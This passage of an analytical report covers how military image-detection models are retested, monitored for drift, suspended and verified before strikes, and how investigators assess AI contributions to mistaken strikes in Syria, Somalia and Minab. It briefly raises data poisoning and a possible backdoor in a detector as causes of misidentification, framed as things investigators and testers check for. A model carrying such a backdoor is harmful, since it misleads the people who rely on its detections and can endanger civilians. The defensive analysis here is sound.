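Retraining can damage a model's existing abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose developers take the detector from the earlier test with 200 launchers and retrain it on snow scenes. It now finds 16 launchers in snow instead of 8, still finds 34 in the forest, but finds only 123 in the desert instead of 133. The total falls only slightly, from 175 to 173. The update is a clear improvement for a command in the Arctic, but a command in the desert should keep the old version.

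JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. Testers can run the old and new versions of the model on the same images and count the objects that only one version finds. This shows what the update has gained and lost more clearly than a separate recall figure for each version.

Some changes that need a new test leave the model file untouched:

| What changes | What to do before relying on the detections |
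|---|---|
| The model's weights, through retraining | Repeat the accuracy tests in every approved condition, and check the new data and model for poisoning |
| The confidence threshold | Recalculate precision and recall from the stored test scores |
| The satellite or the image processing | Test on labelled images from the new source |
| The region or season | Label a local sample, and treat detections only as cues until the results are in |
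| The processors or operating system | Compare the output on stored scenes with the approved output |
| The adversary's paint or equipment | Collect new examples and measure recall on them |
| The use, for example from cue to identification | Write a new assurance case |

The change of use is the easiest to miss, because no engineer has changed anything and every technical check still gives the same result.

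Frequent updates also give faults more chances to get past testing. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that the retest misses. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is then 5% with a single update and 46% with monthly updates (1 − 0.95^12). The tests have to improve as updates become more frequent, and the operator needs to be able to return to the previous version within minutes.

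A good retest does not have to take three months, because running a detector on a few thousand labelled images takes only hours. Most of the delay comes from finding and labelling the images or waiting for a decision. Pierson's proposal for permanent test facilities would shorten the time spent on finding and labelling images. An approver can shorten the wait for a decision by setting limits in advance. For example, the developer may release an update as a cue if recall stays above 85% in every approved condition, false alarms do not rise by more than a fifth, and the sensor and classes are the same. Any update outside those limits goes back to the approver.

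The test images need to be replaced regularly, or the developer will gradually fit the model to them. A new version can be approved for cueing sooner than for identification. Analysts could see its detections immediately, but staff would not enter them in target files until the full test was complete. In the case of the repainted launchers, analysts would find most of the missing vehicles within days, and checking a false detection would take them a minute.

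### Noticing drift

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the images or objects come to differ from those in the training set. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and then fail six months into operational use. It also notes that JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance only "at an appropriate rate", which lets them choose the interval.

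Some signs that a detector is getting worse are easy to monitor. The number of detections may fall without any known change on the ground, confidence scores may drop, or analysts may reject more boxes than usual. To measure recall, someone still has to search images without boxes or check the detector against objects whose positions are known from another source.

The size of the check determines how soon the command notices a problem. Suppose recall has dropped from 90% to 80%, and each month testers check the detector on launchers with known positions:

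| Launchers checked each month | Raise the alarm if the detector finds | Chance of a false alarm at 90% recall | Chance of noticing the fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 37% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 4% | 87% |

With 20 launchers, testers would take almost three months on average to notice the fall. A command that cannot find 100 enemy launchers can include its own vehicles if they resemble the adversary's, but these will not show the effect of the adversary's new paint. Testers should also check after an event likely to matter, such as the first snow or a change of supplier, instead of waiting for the next monthly check.

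JSP 936 adds that where AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should carry out additional checks on its output. Recording the results of those checks can provide data on drift. If analysts correct a label on screen and the software does not save the correction, the command loses one of its best sources of evidence of drift.

### Who can switch a model off

Under JSP 936, staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable limits, and it stays out until someone reviews it at the appropriate level. The rule does not say who may do this on a night shift. An approval should therefore name a person on every shift who can suspend the detector without asking permission. The original approver should have to authorise its return to use, because the people who rely on it will be under pressure to restore it quickly.

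A junior analyst may be the one who notices a fault. *Laying the Groundwork* describes working-level responsible AI officers in military units as a model for success. These officers can report incidents and pass concerns upwards. Such an officer would help here only if analysts know whom to call and do not fear blame for stopping a service that turns out to be sound.

A command can suspend a detector for some uses and keep it for others. If recall collapses in snow, the command can suspend the detector there and continue to use it in the desert. If the detector starts confusing ferries with landing ships, its boxes may still help analysts find ships, but the software should hide the ship type. A complete shutdown is practical only if enough analysts can still search by eye or a previous version still works. Otherwise, the officer on duty may leave a faulty detector running because shutting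 it down seems worse.

In the United States, withdrawing a model may require more than one organisation. NGA can stop supplying an NGA Maven model, but the model's earlier detections may remain in the Maven Smart System, which a different office now oversees. Vendors control the outside models whose detections also appear there. The approval should specify who removes or marks the old detections and who warns allies that use the same model.

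Withdrawing a model also means rechecking its past detections. If a detector passed its check on 1 March and failed on 1 April, nobody knows on which day it became unreliable, so staff have to review every target file that used one of its detections in between. At 40 such detections a day, they would have 1,240 to recheck. Staff can find them only if the record of each detection includes the model's version, the threshold and the time of the image. They should start with the targets that a commander could approve next.

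## Verifying a detection before it supports a strike

Even a well-tested and approved detector makes errors, so someone has to check each detection before it counts as evidence for a strike. Staff can easily skip this check, because a detection tends to look more certain each time it moves between systems.

### How a detection comes to look confirmed

Suppose a detector marks a launcher next to a warehouse, with a confidence score of 0.55. In the earlier search for 200 launchers, only about 15% of the detections were correct. By evening, this one can look like an established fact although nobody has opened the image:

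| What happens | What the next reader sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An export leaves out the confidence score | "Launcher", with no sign of doubt | The receiving system rejects any detection that arrives without its score, model version and image time |
| Staff copy the detection into a target list | A new entry with a new number and the source "Maven" | The copy keeps the original detection's number and a link to the image |
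| The map displays the entry among launchers that analysts have confirmed | Identical symbols | Unverified outputs have their own symbol until a named analyst signs for the change |
| A daily report repeats what is on the map and in the target list | Three mentions that look like three sources | The reader traces each mention back to its origin |

Repetition is the hardest of these to guard against because it is often good evidence. If a pilot, a villager and a radio intercept all place a launcher at the warehouse, it is probably there. But the three mentions in the example all come from a single box that a model drew on one image. A reader should therefore count the images and observers behind a claim rather than the entries that repeat it.

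Readers can verify a detection only if the record shows where the information came from. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not show how intelligence was derived. A leader reading such a report cannot tell whether to ask about an analyst's reasoning or a model's error rate.

### Checking one detection

These checks are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. A detection that fails one becomes a cue again, and the analyst can skip the rest.

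1. **Look at the image itself.** The analyst opens the original picture, ideally with the box and label hidden, and writes down what is there. Measuring helps. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a 12-metre launcher is 24 pixels long, so an object of 14 pixels is probably something else. If the picture is too blurred to tell, the finding is "vehicle, type unknown", whatever the detector's label.
2. **Check its date.** The time that matters is when the satellite took the picture, not when the detection reached the map, because a vehicle may have left since. ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* quotes an industry source who suggests comparing the claimed satellite and time with the satellite's two-line element, a short set of numbers that describes its orbit. This exposes a picture that the satellite could not have taken, but not one that somebody edited afterwards.
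3. **Compare earlier images.** *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts* distinguishes between identifying objects in a single image and comparing images from different times. A comparison can reveal errors that one image cannot. A "launcher" that has not moved for eight months may be a wreck, a storage tank or a decoy, and one that appears every Tuesday morning may be a delivery truck.
4. **Find a source that does not share the model's data.** A second detector trained on the same public dataset adds little, and a second photograph may not expose a good inflatable decoy. Radar images, intercepted messages and witnesses can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons.
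5. **Look for civilian use.** A real launcher may stand beside an occupied block of flats, and a military-looking warehouse may hold food. Analysts can consult lists of schools and hospitals and look at images from several times of day. A person covers about one pixel at this resolution, so an image in which nobody is visible is poor evidence that nobody is there.
6. **Record doubt.** A useful note might read: "Probably a launcher. Image nine hours old. No second source. School 200 metres away, not known whether open." A commander who reads this can order a new image. A tick in a box marked "verified" would have hidden all four problems.

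The note also needs an expiry time. If the target is a vehicle, someone has to confirm shortly before the strike that it is still there and that no civilians have arrived.

### The legal duty to verify

Verification is also a legal duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

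*From Imagery to Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) explains that the law also requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. If analysts can't tell whether an object is a launcher or a school bus, this presumption counts against an attack.

Article 57 sets no required percentage of certainty, so much depends on how "feasible" is interpreted. When Britain ratified the protocol, it took the word to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. An attacker can usually wait a day for another image of a warehouse, but perhaps not if a launcher is about to fire. Better software can also make more checks feasible. If a command can get a radar image in ten minutes, a strike without one will be harder to justify.

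More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but they must still follow customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duties to verify targets and take precautions to be customary, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, though it has disputed parts of the protocol's wording. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

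These duties fall on the attacking force, which cannot transfer them to a vendor by contract or treat a model's accreditation as a substitute for carrying them out. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that regulators have focused on autonomous weapons and overlooked the legal risks of software that only advises people. They warn that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can weaken human oversight.

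### How much a second check helps

In the search for 200 launchers, the detector produced 180 true detections and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose an independent check keeps 90% of the true detections and 5% of the false ones:

- true detections kept = 180 × 90% = 162
- false detections kept = 1,000 × 5% = 50
- precision = 162 / (162 + 50) ≈ 76%

The check raises precision from 15% to 76% but wrongly rejects 18 real launchers. This is a big improvement for a search, but almost a quarter of the remaining detections are still false. Another independent check with the same error rates would leave about 146 true detections and two or three false ones, raising precision to about 98%. A reader who mistakes two copies of the same detection for two independent checks may feel as confident as if both checks had been done, although precision is still 15%.

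The gain shrinks quickly if the check makes the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose that some of the false detections are objects, such as fuel tankers, that always fool the check too, and that it still keeps only 5% of the others:

| False detections that also fool the check | True detections kept | False detections kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 162 | 145 | 53% |
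| 500 | 162 | 525 | 24% |
| All 1,000 | 162 | 1,000 | 14% |

If the check confirms every false detection, precision is slightly lower than with no check, because the check still discards 18 real launchers.

A command can measure this overlap by giving reviewers a sample of the detector's past false detections, mixed with true ones. Using randomly chosen empty ground instead would make the test too easy. Reviewers might accept 1% of random fields as launchers but 40% of the tankers that the detector had already misclassified, and the calculation should use the higher figure.

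People who see the machine's answer before giving their own are not an independent check. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, about 160 people compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. On average, they were no more accurate than the system alone. Some corrected the system's two errors but also overruled it twice when it was right. Only 15 people got every answer right. Comparing faces differs from reading satellite images, but the result is a reason to hide the detector's label until the analyst has written down a judgement.

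### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias will approve many of the detector's errors. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's answers even when the answers are right.

The largest experiment on a task like target identification involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked each person to identify ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

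They did so 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised it by 1.7 points.

These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The differences are also fairly small, and the participants were civilians with nothing at stake. But the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave staff more trusting of it than no training would.

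Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be out of all trials, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

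Both groups also failed to switch to a right answer from the AI in about 45% of trials, the study's measure of algorithm aversion. That figure seems to include many people who already had the right answer, so it is weak evidence of distrust. A clearer result is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. This is a good reason to show reviewers a detector's test results for the conditions in the image.

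The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment can't establish that. They were also better at the practice task, volunteered for the study and took part three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Serving personnel can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract of their paper *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky adds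 in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

That experiment measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to notice a wrong target. A reviewer who approves fewer of a machine's targets may be rejecting the correct ones. More detail could also make people trust a bad recommendation as readily as a good one, so a command should test whether added explanation helps reviewers find errors.

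An Australian experiment, reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closer to testing the effect of a detector's labels. Each of 81 trainee officers watched twelve video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had correct object labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the share of correct decisions. What the person carried mattered far more in most versions of the test.

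The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. They could also see for themselves whether a person held a rifle or a camera. An analyst looking at a vehicle a few pixels long sees much less detail and may depend more on the label. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

Searching sonar images for objects on the seabed is more like an image analyst's work, because targets are rare and the search takes hours. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty personnel trained for this task. Each completed four sessions of up to three hours over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, with some false alarms and misses.

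The software's circles did not improve detection when people were alert. People using the circles stayed about as accurate when they got tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they grew more confident in their false alarms. Nobody did the task tired and without the circles, so the experiment can't show whether the software prevented a decline. The results suggest that an analyst's "high confidence" at the end of a night shift is worth rechecking.

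Practice can also make an aid look more useful than it is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a 2021 experiment with an automated target recognition system, participants' accuracy was 70% in the first session without the aid, 81% and 82% with two versions of it, and 84% in a later session without it. Comparing only the first session with the aided ones would have suggested that the aid raised accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points.

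Wider research helps explain why the results differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. This is reassuring about trained analysts who have time to look, but less so about those who have to clear a queue and are judged on speed.

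These experiments also provide little evidence about objects a detector misses. Kahn and colleagues could measure only how people responded to wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when the software gave no alert. An analyst who sees a box on the launcher but none on the ferry beside it may never look at the ferry. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes a similar point about the commander, who formally authorises the use of force after the system has shaped the choice.

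Procedures can lead even careful people to rely too much on automation. Horowitz and Kahn cite two 2003 accidents in which errors in the Patriot air defence system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had favoured the system's automated settings. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, if an institution rewards speed and apparent certainty, its software will narrow the options before a commander notices there was a choice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend changing training, design and procedures together.

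### A thousand decisions an hour

US Army leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions in an hour, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS. The decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the aim is not 1,000 strikes an hour. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls them "tactical decisions", which obscures this distinction.

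At 1,000 decisions an hour, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel, about the size of the corps' targeting cell, would each have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but not to compare earlier images, find a second source and look for civilian use.

The average matters less if most decisions are easy. Suppose the 20 people dismiss 900 detections at 30 seconds each, which takes 7.5 of their 20 staff hours. That leaves 12.5 hours for the other 100, or 7.5 minutes each. If full verification takes half an hour of staff time, they can verify only 25 in that hour. The remaining 75 would take another 37.5 staff hours, or almost two more hours for the whole team.

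Reports from exercises concentrate on speed. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Whitworth said one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. C4ISRNET reports that a "target pass" in the corps' exercises now takes less than a minute. Neither report gives the time people spent examining the evidence or the share of targets they identified correctly. Exercise organisers could measure both, since they normally know where the targets are.

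CSIS reports that MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as were possible before the system existed. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared many target files in advance. If verifying each target took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, so the number of strikes alone doesn't show that staff skipped the checks.

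### Whether faster tools leave more time for checking

Supporters argue that these tools take over routine work and leave people more time for judgement. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activities in places that everyone is already watching (Lopez, *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*). Probasco describes the manual targeting process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error, from collecting the data to getting permission to fire. Software that carries coordinates from one form to the next removes some of those chances for error. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by CSET, says people will always make the final decisions, while AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds.

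Whether the time saved on paperwork goes into checking depends on how many targets the command then handles. Suppose a team of 20 spends one staff-hour on each target, with 50 minutes for paperwork and 10 for checking, and completes 160 targets in an eight-hour shift. Software then cuts the paperwork to 5 minutes per target. If the team still handles 160 targets, it can spend 55 minutes checking each one. If it handles 640, it has only the original 10 minutes to check each one. At 1,920 targets, paperwork fills the whole shift and leaves no time for checking.

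The public evidence suggests that much of the saving has gone into smaller teams and more targets. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. This leaves fewer people to question a target, unless the software removed almost all the other work. The tenfold increase in strikes suggests that some of the saving also went into more targets. No public figures show that analysts now spend longer verifying each target or catch more errors.

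Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At half an hour per target, verification would take 50 hours a year for the human process and 25 hours a day for the AI system. Faster target production could also increase destruction, even when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they could not attack them all, and that AI targeting systems weaken that restraint. One remedy they discuss is to presume a strike illegal if it relied on such a system and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

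Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical and that a state set on widespread destruction might pursue it without AI. The risk is also lower if a command limits the number of targets to what its staff can verify. If each target takes one person half an hour, 20 people can verify 40 targets an hour, however many detections the software supplies.

A command can test whether new software has improved how its reviewers check detections. It can mix known false detections into the normal queue before and after the software is introduced, with safeguards to stop them from reaching a weapon, and record how long reviewers spend on each one and how many they catch. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 before and catch 70 afterwards, they are missing three times as many errors, though they work faster.

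## Investigating whether a detector contributed to a mistaken strike

After a mistaken strike, an investigator has to find out whether the detector's output was wrong and whether the strike would have gone ahead without it. These are separate questions, because a detector can correctly mark a truck that turns out to be carrying a family, and a false label may make no difference if a pilot has already reported the same target.

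### The investigator's record

| What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The original image, with the sensor and the time of capture | Whether the object was there, and how old the picture was when the strike took place |
| The model's version and settings, including the threshold | Whether the approved model was running, and whether it repeats the error |
| The box, class and confidence score | What the model reported before anyone edited it |
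| The screen as the operator saw it | Whether the score, the image date and any warning were visible |
| Every other source that staff checked, with the result | Whether anything independent supported the detection |
| The people who confirmed the target and approved the strike, with times | Who decided, what they knew and how long they had |

No single organisation normally holds all the records an investigator needs. The imagery firm has the original picture, the model's host knows which version ran, and the command knows who approved the strike. An investigator can connect these records only if each detection keeps the same identification number from the model to the target file, and can trust them only if nobody could edit the logs afterwards.

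Suppose a strike hits a bus that a detector had labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.55. The investigator runs the stored model on the stored image. If the result is different, either another model was running on the day or something changed the output before it reached the map. If the result is the same, the investigator can test the model on images of 100 similar buses. If it labels 30 of them launchers, it has a general weakness that testers should have found. If it mislabels only this bus, and no longer does so after the investigator edits a tarpaulin on the roof out of the image, a backdoor becomes a serious possibility, though the cause could also be a natural flaw.

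To test whether the detector's label influenced anyone, the investigator can give the image to 40 analysts who know nothing about the strike, half with the detector's box and half without. Rerunning the model does not show this. If 11 of 20 analysts see a launcher with the box and only 2 of 20 see one without it, the box probably swayed the original analyst too. If nearly everyone sees a launcher either way, the picture was misleading, and the command might have struck the bus even without the detector.

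No such record is public for the three cases below. In the Syria and Somalia cases, "Maven" means the early Project Maven models, built mainly for drone video. In the Iran case, it means the Maven Smart System (MSS), and the images at issue came from satellites.

### A vehicle in Barisha, Syria

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, US helicopters attacked a vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends had been driving him home. The three had spent the day working at an olive press.

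Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) relays the account in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi does not name the sensor, but Maven was almost certainly processing video from an aircraft, not a satellite image, because it picked out a moving vehicle during a night raid.

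On this account, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would record no error. If Barakat is right, the mistake was about who was inside, which no detector could have determined from the vehicle's shape. The detection may still have helped cause the deaths, because a commander cannot order an attack on a vehicle that nobody has noticed. How much it contributed depends on whether the helicopter crews or the troops on the ground would have seen the vehicle a minute later without it.

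The label on the operator's screen could also matter, because "enemy vehicle" would have suggested who was inside, a judgment that "vehicle" would have left to the commander. Neither the label nor the time between detection and attack appears to be public.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether either review considered Maven's role.

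### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The Intercept's version is Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts and shares in the table come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the other figures follow from them:

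| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 to the higher toll per strike. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

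Chance could partly explain why the share of strikes that harmed civilians was larger, at one in five of 153 strikes (about 31) compared with one in seven of 64 (about 9). If the true risk had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty. Even without AI, looser rules would probably lead to more and riskier strikes, which is the pattern in the table. Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. Comparing those months with the first months of Maven would be fairer, but it would leave few strikes to compare.

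The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the "after" column may mix strikes that Maven influenced with others it did not. If Maven contributed to only 30 of the 153 strikes, and the other 123 harmed civilians as often as before, almost half of those 30 would have had to harm civilians to account for the whole rise. If Maven contributed to all 153, one in five would be enough.

The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. An investigator with a record of each strike could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. But reliably distinguishing a 14% risk of civilian harm from a 20% risk would require about 600 strikes of each type, and Airwars documented 217 strikes in total.

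Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reply to the advocates, but it does not establish that Maven increased harm. Maven could also have raised the death toll by helping crews find more targets, without making any single strike more dangerous. Some of the 35 deaths associated with the increase in strikes would then be partly due to Maven, but a more permissive policy alone would produce the same figures.

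Somalia may also be a poor guide to other wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American conflicts of the time.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed most of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it.

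Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian officials gave the highest figure in March, according to The New York Times (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, and in April Minab's prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and a UN fact-finding mission reported the same figures in September. The later counts deserve more weight because investigators checked them against individual victims.

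The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, and still labelled the building as military.

The right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

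Staff reportedly used satellite images that were seven years old, but their age does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016, so a 2019 image should already have shown it. Later images could also have shown a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, but these would have helped only if someone had compared them with the old label. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

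### Why Minab is not a known detection error

None of these reports describes an object detector misidentifying the school. The building reached the target list through a database entry, and a detector that labelled it "building" would have been correct.

Software that compares images from different dates might have helped. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a human review of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer-vision comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The Pentagon's unpublished findings could still show that a detector played some part.

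The case matters for detections because a database entry can be just as unverified as a detection. Both are labels that a person or a model gave to an object at one moment, and both look current on a map until someone checks them. If one building in 500 on a target list passed into civilian use every year, about 14 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after seven years without updates (1 − 0.998^7 ≈ 1.4%), even if all were right at the start. If every entry had an expiry date, staff would at least know which buildings to check again.

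Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check might well have flagged a school that had a website. But many civilian buildings don't appear online, so a command could not treat a missing entry as evidence that a building is military.

### Whether people or software were at fault

In March, people familiar with the campaign and former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame because they had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But the investigation had only just begun, and these sources were anonymous.

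Later reports give the software a larger role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but also cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg in a report published in October that MSS had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

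These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, MSS turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. The legal researcher Natali Gbele argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the phrase "human error" hides the software's role, and that commanders' duty to verify targets includes checking how reliable such software is. This fits Bloomberg's account well, because staff who took the recommendation as a second opinion were still relying on the same outdated entry.

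The same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of old maps. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had assumed the CIA had checked the site. The base at Minab had probably been on a target list for years, so the school might have been struck even if staff had compiled the list by hand.

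To judge how much MSS contributed, an investigator would need to find out which checks staff skipped because the software was fast or looked reliable. Bloomberg's sources said that MSS cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. They also said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. If the cuts were the reason, the specialists would have been absent even with slower software. The Decoder mentions an optional vetting step to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place.

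Jack Shanahan, who used to lead Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), other former officials said that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. But even when it works as intended, a program designed to rank database entries can recommend a school as a target.

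### Official findings and questions from Congress

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation. The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to a public admission when he said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). No report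 appears to have been published since the elections on 3 November.

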